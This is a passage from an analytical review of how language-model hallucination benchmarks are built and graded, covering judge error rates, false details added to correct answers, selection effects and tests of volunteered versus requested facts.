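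In 2026, OpenAI turned to harder material by testing models on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports how often a model made any error in its new reply and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated reported errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that Astra improved substantially on Sol by both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings.

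An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covered three sets of prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult, high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The updated Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller Luna's was over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

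Each flagged conversation is one in which an earlier model failed, so error rates on them will be much higher than in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. Using these conversations can also make a new model look better than it is compared with the old one. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 10 out of 100 conversations, but mostly not the same ones. If users flag the old model's ten failures and a tester replays them, the old model may fail on most of them again, while the new model fails on perhaps one. The new model would look far more reliable, even though both models had the same error rate across the 100 conversations.

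The August results show no sign of such an effect. Sol and Luna each improved about as much on the typical fact-heavy conversations as on the flagged ones. Another limitation of flagged conversations is that they include only errors that somebody noticed. Users may well find out that a completion date they asked for was wrong, but they have little reason to look up height records they never asked about. The reported errors therefore probably include too few unprompted misstatements. The measure of whether the new reply contains any error is less affected, because the judge checks the rest of the reply too.

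### Follow-up questions and citations

LongFact has become too easy to distinguish the best models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues note in *HalluHard* (2026) that the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on it, even without browsing. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. One is about how survival analysis, a statistical method, handles incomplete observations. After each of the model's first two replies, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three replies. Except in coding, the prompts include an instruction to cite sources in the text.

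For each cited claim, the judge checks whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The judge opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, whereas SAFE would see only search snippets. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but writes that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim fails because the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For coding, the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and one made-up package or function fails the whole reply.

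The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 60% without search. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell from 54% to 38% with search. Both models date from late 2025, so these rates do not describe the current best models. Search helped far more with finding real sources than with describing them accurately. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus's citations that failed the first check from 39% to 7%, but 30% of Opus's claims still lacked support in the cited source, as did 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

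These rates count a true claim with the wrong year in its citation as a hallucination, along with any description that the source supports only in part. The overall average also combines claim-level rates for three subjects with a response-level rate for coding. A rate of 30% or 60% therefore does not mean that this share of what the models wrote was false. The prompt also requires exact references, which a model without web access has to recall from memory. Some of the invented references may therefore be induced misstatements that the model would not have made in an ordinary conversation.

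To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues checked at most five randomly chosen claims per reply. They argue that this limit makes models with long and short replies easier to compare. It stops long replies from dominating the average, but a model that makes only a few safe claims still scores better than one that attempts more.

Hallucination rates rose in later replies on the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that models repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first replies. That leaves room for other explanations, such as the possibility that follow-up questions ask for more obscure details. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later replies, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests that narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

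### When the grader is wrong

Mistakes by the models that split and check the claims affect all of these scores. A splitter can count one statement several times. Song and colleagues report that SAFE took a sentence about Longwood House and extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums and that it is one of the best in the world. If a splitter turned reply A's single false claim into three overlapping ones, the reply's error rate would rise from 10% to 25%. *MedScore* (2025) lists other faults in the splitting of medical answers, such as invented claims and missing conditions. A splitter might shorten "This drug is safe unless you are pregnant" to "this drug is safe", and the model would be marked down for a false claim it didn't make.

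Splitting too little has the opposite effect. In an analysis of grading errors, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers sometimes accepted a compound claim on partial evidence. If the tower's completion date and its height record stayed together as one claim, a checker could accept the false 1950 record because the evidence for 1889 was good. Some claims are also hard to split. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A grader can confirm the title and the reputation separately without learning whether one strengthened the other.

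Splitting errors seem fairly rare with good tools, at least in encyclopaedic text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared several splitters and judged 1.1% of their claims invalid. Over 90% of the invalid claims came from two methods, SAFE and DnD. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from their own splitter. One claim misrepresented the reply, 13 made no sense without context, and the splitter had missed three others. *ElementCheck* (2026) reduces the need to split replies into separate claims by checking elements within each sentence.

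Checking the claims is harder. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten replies, which took around ten hours. The two agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source backed a claim. The HalluHard judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. OpenAI reported only 75% agreement between humans and the judge it used for the GPT-5 production prompts. Its staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find real errors that the humans had missed. They may be right, but this was the company's own interpretation, and 25% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

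A judge's mistakes can also make a model's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If 5% of a model's claims are false, the measured error rate will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%. If a better model makes false claims 2% of the time, the measured rate will be 6.5%. The true error rate fell by 60%, but the measured rate fell by only about 26%, because most of the claims the judge still rejects are true.

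An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the measured rate by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%. This turns 8.75% back into 5% and 6.5% back into 2%. The correction requires separate figures for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims, which a single agreement percentage does not provide. *EAVer* partly meets this requirement, with one score for how well its agent extracts claims and another, the false support rate, for unsupported claims that the agent accepts.

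## What happens to false details added to a correct answer?

In the Eiffel Tower example, the model gives the right completion date but adds a false height record. Depending on the benchmark, the grader may ignore the error, note it separately, take off a few points or fail the whole reply. The choice matters most for models that write more than the question requires.

### Overlooking the addition or noting it separately

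Under SimpleQA, the reply passes because a height record doesn't contradict "1889". The added detail would affect the grade only if it contradicted the date, for instance by saying the tower was unfinished in 1890. This rule suits a test of single facts because the grader never has to look anything up. But the grades don't record added details, so nobody can tell from them how often a stricter rule would change the result.

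In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic and had people label the replies. If the main answer is right but some of the added information is inaccurate, the annotators label the reply "no hallucination" but also record the false passage as a "partial hallucination". They would do this for the Eiffel Tower reply, recording its claim about 1950.

The results table lists partial hallucination rates of 0.00 to 0.04 under a percentage heading, but these are probably proportions, since a single reply out of 827 would already be 0.12%. If so, false additions to correct answers appeared in almost none of o3's replies and about 4% of Grok 4's. Counting those replies as failures would raise Grok 4's factual hallucination rate from 65% to about 69%, and Claude Opus 4's from 33% to about 36%.

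The test was likely to produce low figures for false additions. Its prompt told models to answer briefly and without additional details, and the annotators recorded false additions only in replies not otherwise labelled as hallucinations. A model that usually gets the main answer wrong therefore has few replies in which a false addition can be counted, however often it makes them. Only about a third of Grok 4's replies qualified, and roughly 12% of those contained a false addition. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4 is about 5%.

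Alansari and Luqman suggest that wordier models add more unsupported details. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 25 words per reply and had more partial hallucinations than GPT-5, which averaged eight. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Grok 4 had the most partial hallucinations but averaged only 14 words. Most of the false additions were numbers or names.

### Absent from the reference, or false?

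*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at the University of Helsinki, describes two stricter rules. The first counts a reply as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. The second counts it as one only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false.

Both rules fail the Eiffel Tower reply, but they treat true additions differently. If the model had written "1889, and the Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930", the first rule would still fail the reply because the reference contains only the date, while the second would pass it. The researchers prefer the second rule for general-knowledge questions because a short reference isn't meant to list everything that is true. They accept the first for tasks such as summarising, where a reply should stay within its source.

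To measure the difference, the researchers collected 900 replies from three small open models to 300 questions. One annotator labelled all of them under the second rule, searching the web when the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the replies and agreed with the first on 90%. The researchers then had GPT-5-mini judge the replies with prompts that stated one rule or the other in a similar format. Changing the rule changed 30% of the verdicts with short prompts and 34% with longer ones. Keeping the second rule and changing only the format changed 4%.

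With the short prompts, the judge made these mistakes:

| Rule in the prompt | Good replies wrongly failed (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim absent from the reference | 266 | 13 |
| Only contradicted or false claims | 60 | 67 |

The second rule produced far fewer false alarms but about five times as many misses. The first rule also fails true additions, so a judge using it can fail a false addition without identifying it as false. Under the second rule, the judge has to detect the falsehood, and the only evidence in the prompt was the reference answer. If the judge made the same error about 1950 as the model, it would pass the reply. The counts also include wrong main answers, so we can't tell from them how many of the missed errors were additions.

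The researchers removed the extra material from a sample of replies to check whether it caused the false alarms. Under the first rule, the share of good replies that the judge wrongly failed fell from 53% to 23%. The additions therefore explain somewhat more than half of the false alarms in that sample.

Results also depend on the judge. Given the same short prompt with the first rule, GPT-5.4 failed 76% of the good replies and Claude Opus 4.7 only 17%. With a prompt that spelled out the second rule, they failed 15% and 11%. A benchmark with a vague rule could therefore produce a very different hallucination rate if the judge changed. Even with the second rule, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer replies, from 4–5% of the shortest to 18–19% of the longest complete ones.

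### Exemptions and partial penalties

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about audio clips, using 12,000 questions designed to make the model invent something. Half of the questions concern facts about the world, and some of these contain a false premise, such as that Alberta is a US state. For these factual questions, the judge model's instructions count a specific wrong answer as a hallucination. But if the model gives a wrong fact while rejecting or ignoring the false premise, that fact "stays grounded even when wrong" and isn't counted.

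Suppose a user asks why builders waited until 1925 to finish the Eiffel Tower. A model replies that they finished it in 1889, but wrongly adds that it remained the world's tallest structure until 1950. The reply passes because the model rejected the premise. If the user had only asked when the tower was finished, this exception would not apply. The verdict would depend on whether the judge treated the height record as part of the answer or as what the instructions call "a passing aside".

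The exception follows from the questions' purpose, which is to test whether a model accepts a false premise. It fits less well with Soi and colleagues' criticism that earlier audio benchmarks overlook unsupported details in otherwise correct replies. Their instructions are also much stricter about invented sources. If a question cites a reference book that doesn't exist, a model that declines to answer still fails if it says the book doesn't cover the point, because that treats the book as real.

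Soi and colleagues do not report how many verdicts the exception changed. The exception can only have helped replies that passed, which on false-premise questions ranged from 17% for MiMo-Audio Instruct to 74% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The effect could be large for a model that often spots the false premise but gets the correction wrong.

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for faults instead of failing replies outright. It tested 20 models on 15 questions about code in real software projects, and each question has its own marking scheme. A reply starts with full marks and loses more points for false information than for omissions. One question, worth seven points, is about two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ data structure. A reply loses one point if it does not say whether the two differ, and two points if it wrongly says that they don't.

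A similar scheme for the Eiffel Tower might deduct one point for omitting the date and two for getting it wrong. It would deduct nothing for the false height record unless it had a line about height records. Mohammed and colleagues revised each scheme after reading a sample of model replies, so a common false addition should have its own line, but a rare one could go unpenalized.

The paper presents the benchmark as a target for research into trustworthy assistants, but does not argue for a particular ratio between deductions for false statements and deductions for omissions. The ratio can affect scores substantially. Qwen 3 Coder lost 17.8 percentage points to false information, more than any other model, and scored 50%. If the benchmark deducted twice as much for each false statement as for the matching omission, as in the C++ example, equal deductions would have raised the model's score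 to about 59%.

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B gave false information on only seven of the 15 questions, fewer than any model except Grok 4. But they left out so much that they scored lower overall than the leading models, even with the heavier penalty. On average, the 20 models gave false information on 58% of the questions. That figure includes wrong answers to the question itself, so it does not measure false additions alone.

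The next table applies each rule to the original Eiffel Tower reply and to the version with the true addition about 1930. In both cases, the user asks only for the date.

| Rule | False addition | True addition |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Passes | Passes |
| HalluScore | Passes, but annotators record the false passage | Passes |
| Absent from the reference | Fails | Fails |
| Contradicted or false | Fails if the judge recognises the error | Passes |
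| MISHAP-Bench | Fails, unless the judge treats it as a passing aside | Passes |
| RubberDuckBench | Loses points if the marking scheme covers it | Loses nothing |

### Additions to source documents

Sometimes the reference is a collection of documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on research a journalist might do. They used 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. Their five prompts ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to precise questions about particular court cases. They varied the number of documents each tool received, from 10 up to 300 where the tool allowed it, and collected 40 replies. One of the researchers checked every sentence.

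Twelve of the 40 replies (30%) contained at least one hallucination, and those 12 contained about 36 in total. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which provides citations with its replies. The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations, but with at most 15 replies per tool, the gap could be due to chance.

The false details were more often unsupported descriptions of the documents than invented names or numbers, which were rare. For example, the models claimed that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact. In a more serious case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

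The prompts concerned arguments and court cases, so the remarks about readership look like unprompted claims. They are not necessarily misstatements, since a newspaper article probably is written for a general audience. Hagar and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination if the documents did not support it, a rule much like the first of the two Helsinki rules. The 30% figure therefore measures how often replies contained unsupported claims, some of which may be true. A journalist could still object to the remarks about readership because they are unsourced.

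### What outside checking would cost

A reference answer can show whether an added detail is true only if the reference covers the same fact. A reference answer of "1889" rules out the claim that the tower was unfinished in 1890, but it can't be used to check a claim about when another building became taller. A grader who has only the reference can ignore the addition, mark it wrong because the reference doesn't mention it, or rely on memory. A longer reference helps only with the additions its writers foresaw, and it takes time to write. Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 person-hours on each marking scheme, or about 180 hours for 15 questions.

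The alternative is to look up the added details. The Helsinki annotators did this but did not record how often, so their study can't be used to estimate the work involved. Figures from long-form tests allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model adds one checkable claim to each of its 4,326 SimpleQA answers. At about five minutes per claim, the pace of HalluHard's annotators, checking that one model's claims would take 360 hours. Claims about towers would probably be faster to check than HalluHard's legal and research citations. At its usual rate, VeriScore would need about 11,000 calls to models and search engines, and a little over five hours if it checked the claims one at a time.

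A random sample of 400 replies would be enough to estimate a true rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, with less than a tenth of the work of checking every reply.

Automatic search also has limits. The MISHAP-Bench judge can make at most three searches per reply. According to its instructions, questions usually ask for two specific facts and the judge should check both, which leaves one search for anything else. Giving the judge web search barely changed how often it agreed with human annotators, but search may still be useful. The instructions describe the annotators as having read exactly what the judge reads, so their labels may miss errors that only a search would expose.

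### Reporting two columns

A benchmark that can check added claims could report false ones in a separate column from answer errors. A grader would first mark the part of each reply that answers the question, and that part would be compared with the reference as usual. A checker with outside evidence would then label every other claim true, false or unresolved. Replies with wrong answers, which HalluScore's separate column leaves out, should go through the same steps, because a model that gets the date wrong can also invent a height record.

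The column for added errors needs two figures. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 1,000 questions and get 150 wrong, but model A adds 200 claims and model B adds 2,000.

| Model | Replies with a wrong answer | Replies with a false addition | False share of added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 2% | 10% (20 of 200) |
| B | 15% | 9% | 5% (100 of 2,000) |

Grading only the answer would give both models the same error rate. Each addition from model B is more likely to be true, but its replies are more than four times as likely to include a false one. A reader who sees only one of the last two columns could easily pick the wrong model for their purpose.

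The prompts would have to change as well, because forbidding explanation, as AA-Omniscience does, or asking for brevity, as HalluScore does, suppresses the additions that the new column is meant to count. Unresolved claims would also need to be reported separately, since search results often leave a claim undecided, as Song and colleagues found.

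## Do models err more when they volunteer a fact than when asked for it?

Comparing a model's error rates on short-form and long-form tests doesn't reliably show whether it errs more when it volunteers a fact, because the tests involve different facts. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA, a short-form test, while models in the GPT-5 family can reach an error rate of around 1% on LongFact, a long-form test. But SimpleQA's writers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, whereas a model that describes a topic in its own words can keep to facts it can state correctly.

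This *selection effect* can hide real harm to recall. Suppose a topic has 100 easy facts and 100 hard ones, and that free writing makes a model slightly worse at recalling both kinds. When the model chooses which facts to include, it writes down 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. For the table, we assume that the facts it picks are typical of their group.

| Test | Easy facts right | Hard facts right | Error rate |
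|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for all 200 facts | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 30% |
| The model writes freely | 72 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 21% |
| Someone asks for the same 100 facts | 76 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 15% |

Writing freely raised the error rate on the chosen facts from 15% to 21% (last row). A comparison of benchmarks would show only the first two rows, so volunteered claims would seem safer.

Real models do select in this way. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, asked six models for biographies of 500 people and excluded replies that contained no real biography. Claude 3 Opus gave no real biography for 42% of the people and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none for 30%, usually saying that they lacked enough verified information. For Mixtral-8x7B, the figure was only 0.4%. An error rate for Claude 3 Opus therefore covers only the people it wrote about,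 while one for Mixtral covers nearly everyone.

Training can strengthen the effect. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on example answers after removing every claim the model couldn't reliably recall. Evidence then supported 56% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 36% after ordinary training on the same examples. But the model refused to write about 252 of 500 people, up from 4, and its total number of supported claims fell by about half. These figures imply that each biography it wrote still had around ten supported claims, while the number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Becker and colleagues attribute the better score to a more conservative policy and warn against reading it as greater accuracy at equal coverage.

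The training data for *Only Say What You Know* show the same thing without any change in the model. GPT-5 revised 1,000 answers to remove or soften material from unreliable reasoning steps, which raised the average share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The original answer and reasoning fully supported 96% of the revised answers, so almost none of the gain came from new knowledge.

### The same facts, alone and together

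A fair comparison has to test the same fact both ways. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did so in October 2025 with SLAQ, the benchmark that contains the five-part request about the Punic Wars. It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from much-viewed pages and half from little-viewed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote five questions about each topic and one long request that combined them. The researchers checked all 3,600 items by hand and corrected 77. They then tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size.

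For each fact, let S be 1 if the model is right when asked for it alone and 0 if it is wrong, and let L be the same for the long request. The benchmark has four measures:

- Short-form accuracy is the average of S.
- Long-form accuracy is the average of L.
- Alignment is the share of facts for which S = L.
- Signed alignment is the average of a score that is 1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right.

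Two answers count as aligned if both are correct or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. For example, if a model dated the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one reply and to 264–241 AD in the other, the answers would count as aligned.

Most models were right on 30–50% of facts in either format, and all but the two smallest did better when asked for each fact alone. Alignment, the share of facts with the same result in both formats, was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model. Most mismatches were facts that the model got right alone and wrong in the long reply. Some went the other way, so the difference in accuracy is smaller than the mismatch rate. For example, if a model gets 15 facts in 100 right only when asked for them alone and 10 right only in the long reply, alignment is 75% but accuracy differs by five points.

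Signed alignment was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this their most critical finding, since it means the models were wrong in both formats more often than they were right in both. However, the measure follows directly from the two accuracies. Let b be the share of facts right in both formats, w the share wrong in both, and m the share right in only one. Adding the accuracies counts b twice and m once, and b + w + m = 1, so

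short-form accuracy + long-form accuracy = 2b + m = 1 + (b − w).

The signed alignment, b − w, is negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%. A negative value therefore shows that the questions were hard for these models, but it does not measure consistency.

The steady 73–78% alignment also does not imply equal consistency, because the alignment expected by chance depends on a model's accuracy. A model that is right half the time in each format would match itself on 50% of facts by chance, and one that is right a quarter of the time would match itself on about 63%. An alignment of 75% is therefore stronger evidence of consistency in the more accurate model.

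Within the long replies, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once increasingly strains the model. The order of the questions probably contributes too, because someone writing five questions about an article tends to start with the main facts. Most models scored below 51.3% even when the questions were asked separately, which suggests that the first questions were easier than average. Shuffling the five facts would separate the two explanations.

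Runs of right or wrong answers raise a similar problem. A model that had just got four facts right was right on the next one 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three mistakes in a row, its accuracy was 24%, down from 45%. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. But runs also appear when a model knows some topics better than others. If it gets 80% of facts right on half the topics and 20% on the rest, and no answer affects any other, it will be right 68% of the time after a right answer and 32% of the time after a wrong one. SLAQ deliberately mixes famous and obscure topics, so some of its momentum must come from differences in how well the model knows them.

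The researchers also switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to find which ones produced each answer. They then compared the components behind the short and long answers. The overlap was greater for facts the model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one. A simple classifier could use these similarities to tell the two groups apart with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the idea that a model can hold a fact and still fail to retrieve it in a longer reply.

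SLAQ is good evidence that small models recall a fact less reliably when they have to supply several at once. It doesn't cover volunteered facts, since the models were prompted to provide only what was requested.

### False claims that a model rejects on its own

An older experiment came closer to testing volunteered claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps. When asked whether 9677 is prime, for instance, GPT-4 replied that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The user had asked only for a yes or no, so GPT-4 volunteered the multiplication. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

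The researchers called this *snowballing*. Over 95% of replies began with "Yes" or "No", so the model committed to an answer before working it out, then made up facts to support it. The researchers asked 500 questions each about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Whenever a model got one wrong, they extracted the false claim from its explanation and asked about that claim separately. The table shows how many of these false claims each model rejected.

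| Subject of the false claim | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights between cities | 396 of 410 | 417 of 442 |
| Factors of a prime number | 125 of 339 | 346 of 374 |
| A senator's state and college | 98 of 153 | 323 of 435 |

Zhang and colleagues found that, when asked about false claims they had volunteered, ChatGPT rejected an average of 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of their errors.

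The percentages don't measure how much volunteering increases errors, though, because the researchers re-asked only about false claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and gets 80 right, and would also get 80 right if asked for each fact separately, with the mistakes in one setting independent of those in the other. It would correct 16 of its 20 false claims, or 80%, but it would also get 16 of its 80 true claims wrong, so its error rate would stay at 20%. A model could also reject a false claim by answering "no" to a follow-up question, so one inclined to say "no" would do well without knowing the facts.

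The researchers also chose questions likely to trigger the problem. When they added "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to 4%, although it could still reject about 95% of the false claims behind its few remaining errors. Many current models reason before they reply, which makes them much less likely to commit to a wrong answer at the start and then support it with false claims.

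That makes replication on newer models important, but recent papers on snowballing mostly study other questions. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows errors through a chain of AI agents and finds that they become harder to detect at each handover. *MM-Snowball* (2026) plants a false premise in a conversation about an image and studies the errors this induces.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which studied 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The pattern persisted in replies that mixed true and false claims, which partly controls for topic difficulty. However, neighbouring claims often concern the same event, and a model with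 little information about that event may get both wrong without the first error causing the second.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable depends on measuring the increase in errors relative to each model's starting error rate. On one set of open requests, the smallest Qwen3 model had an error rate of 63% at the start of its replies, which rose by a relative 14% by the end. The largest model's rate started at 11% and rose by a relative 153%. Their final error rates were therefore roughly 72% and 28%, so the largest model was still far more accurate.

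In a further experiment, after a model made a false claim, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer it away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut the rate of later false claims by 35–74%. Early word choices evidently affect later accuracy, but because the stronger model guided the correction, the result doesn't establish that the weaker model would have got the same facts right if asked for them. The experiment also didn't replicate the 2023 test, because it didn't use fresh sessions.

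### Separate checks on a draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for correcting a model's replies by asking it again about the facts in them. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model might write a question about where she was born, answer "Chicago" and remove her from the list.

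With Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names on such lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. This gap is weaker evidence for asking separately than it looks, because the two figures concern different tasks. To make a list, the model has to recall people who fit a description, while a checking question names the person and requires only a birthplace. The names on the list were also requested, so the 17% isn't an accuracy rate for volunteered claims.

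The method also improved biographies, where the model does choose its own facts. The average share of supported facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives roughly nine supported facts per biography both before and after, while unsupported facts fell from about seven to between three and four. As in the Qwen3-4B experiment, most of the improvement came from leaving out false claims.

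Whether the model can see its draft and how the checking questions are phrased both matter for any future test. The biographies were more accurate when the model answered the questions without seeing its draft, which suggests that it tends to repeat errors it can see. Open questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no ones, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a proposed fact whether or not it was true. This is the opposite of the bias towards "no" that could have inflated the snowballing results, so the effect of yes-or-no questions may depend on their wording.

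### Why longer replies contain more errors

If models state what they know best first, volunteered claims should become less accurate as a reply gets longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. About 94.5% of claims were true in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. Descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, showed a smaller fall, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

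These averages understate how much worse the extra material was. If the longer biographies kept the claims from the shorter ones and made as many claims per word, about 10.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were false, nearly twice the 5.5% in the first 100 words.

The researchers tested three explanations. The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. They changed details in a biography's opening sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In the continuations, 91.2% of claims were true after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one. The truth of one claim had a correlation of about 0.1 with the truth of the next, and almost none with that of later claims. The researchers concluded that propagation was weak and brief.

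This result conflicts with Chakrabarti less than it seems to. If 8% of a model's claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 17% of claims are false after a false one and about 7% after a true one. That ratio, about 2.4, is larger than any Chakrabarti found. The disagreement is mainly about causes. The altered biographies are direct evidence that an early error does little harm to GPT-4o's later claims, but the test was mild. A model can describe a career accurately even when the birth date is wrong, whereas a model that has wrongly called a number composite must give false factors to stay consistent.

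The second explanation was that models become less accurate as they write more. GPT-4o wrote a section about a person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section about their career. About 92.5% of the claims in the career section were true, and that share barely changed as the first section grew from about 100 words to over 400.

The remaining explanation was what Zhao and colleagues call *facts exhaustion*, in which the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and turns to ones it recalls less reliably. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts, and balanced the prompts so that each part received equal space overall. Splitting the space raised the share of true claims by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for instance from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. With a second subject to write about, the model needed fewer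 of the less reliable details about the first.

Facts exhaustion is the best supported of the three explanations, although the evidence comes from a single model that is now old. If the later claims in a long biography are false because the model has barely learned the facts, it would probably also get many of them wrong when asked directly. A high error rate in volunteered claims would then mean that the model had gone beyond what it had learned, not that volunteering had made its recall worse. The prompt would also be partly responsible for the errors, since a request for 500 words about an obscure judge pushes the model to fill the space.

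### A fully paired test

The missing experiment would start from claims that a model volunteered. Tu and colleagues came closest to running it. They split the models' biographies into claims, had GPT-4 Turbo turn each claim into a question and answer, and gave the pair back to the model that had written the biography. For example, the claim that the actor Lanny Flaherty is American became a question about his nationality with "American" as the proposed answer. The model then had to choose "true", "false" or "none of the above".

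Unlike the snowballing study, this one covered true claims as well as false ones. The models were poor at recognising their own false claims, and even the strongest accepted only about half of their true ones. The results may differ from the earlier ones partly because a model can check a factor by calculation and a flight by rereading the prompt, while a biographical claim depends on memory. Adding "none of the above" to the answer options made ChatGPT stop accepting many true claims it had previously accepted. Because the model always saw the proposed answer, the test measured whether it could recognise a fact, not whether it could supply one.

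A test that measured recall would have these steps:

1. Let the model reply to ordinary requests, including both direct questions and open ones, without any instruction about length.
2. Extract the claims and label each one as requested or volunteered before anyone checks whether it is true.
3. Turn every volunteered claim, true or false, into an open question that makes sense on its own and doesn't reveal the answer.
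4. Put each question to the same model in a fresh session, with the same tools and reasoning settings.
5. Grade the volunteered claim and the separate answer against the same evidence, without telling the grader which is which.

The third step is the hardest. The false claim that the Eiffel Tower held its height record until 1950 is easy to turn into a question, because "When did the Eiffel Tower stop being the world's tallest structure?" has a true answer. But if the model had volunteered that the tower's designer won a prize that never existed, asking which prize he won would add a false premise, which might itself cause any error in the answer. The question would have to ask whether he won a prize at all.

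The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even for simple facts. To account for this, Becker and colleagues had another model write five different questions for each claim in their training examples, then sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. The same procedure could work on volunteered claims, with abstentions recorded separately, because a count of wrong answers would miss the problem of a model that volunteers a claim and then says "I don't know" when asked about it.

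Suppose the test produced these results for 1,000 volunteered claims, with no abstentions:

| | Right when asked | Wrong when asked |
|---|---|---|
| True when volunteered | 880 | 20 |
| False when volunteered | 50 | 50 |

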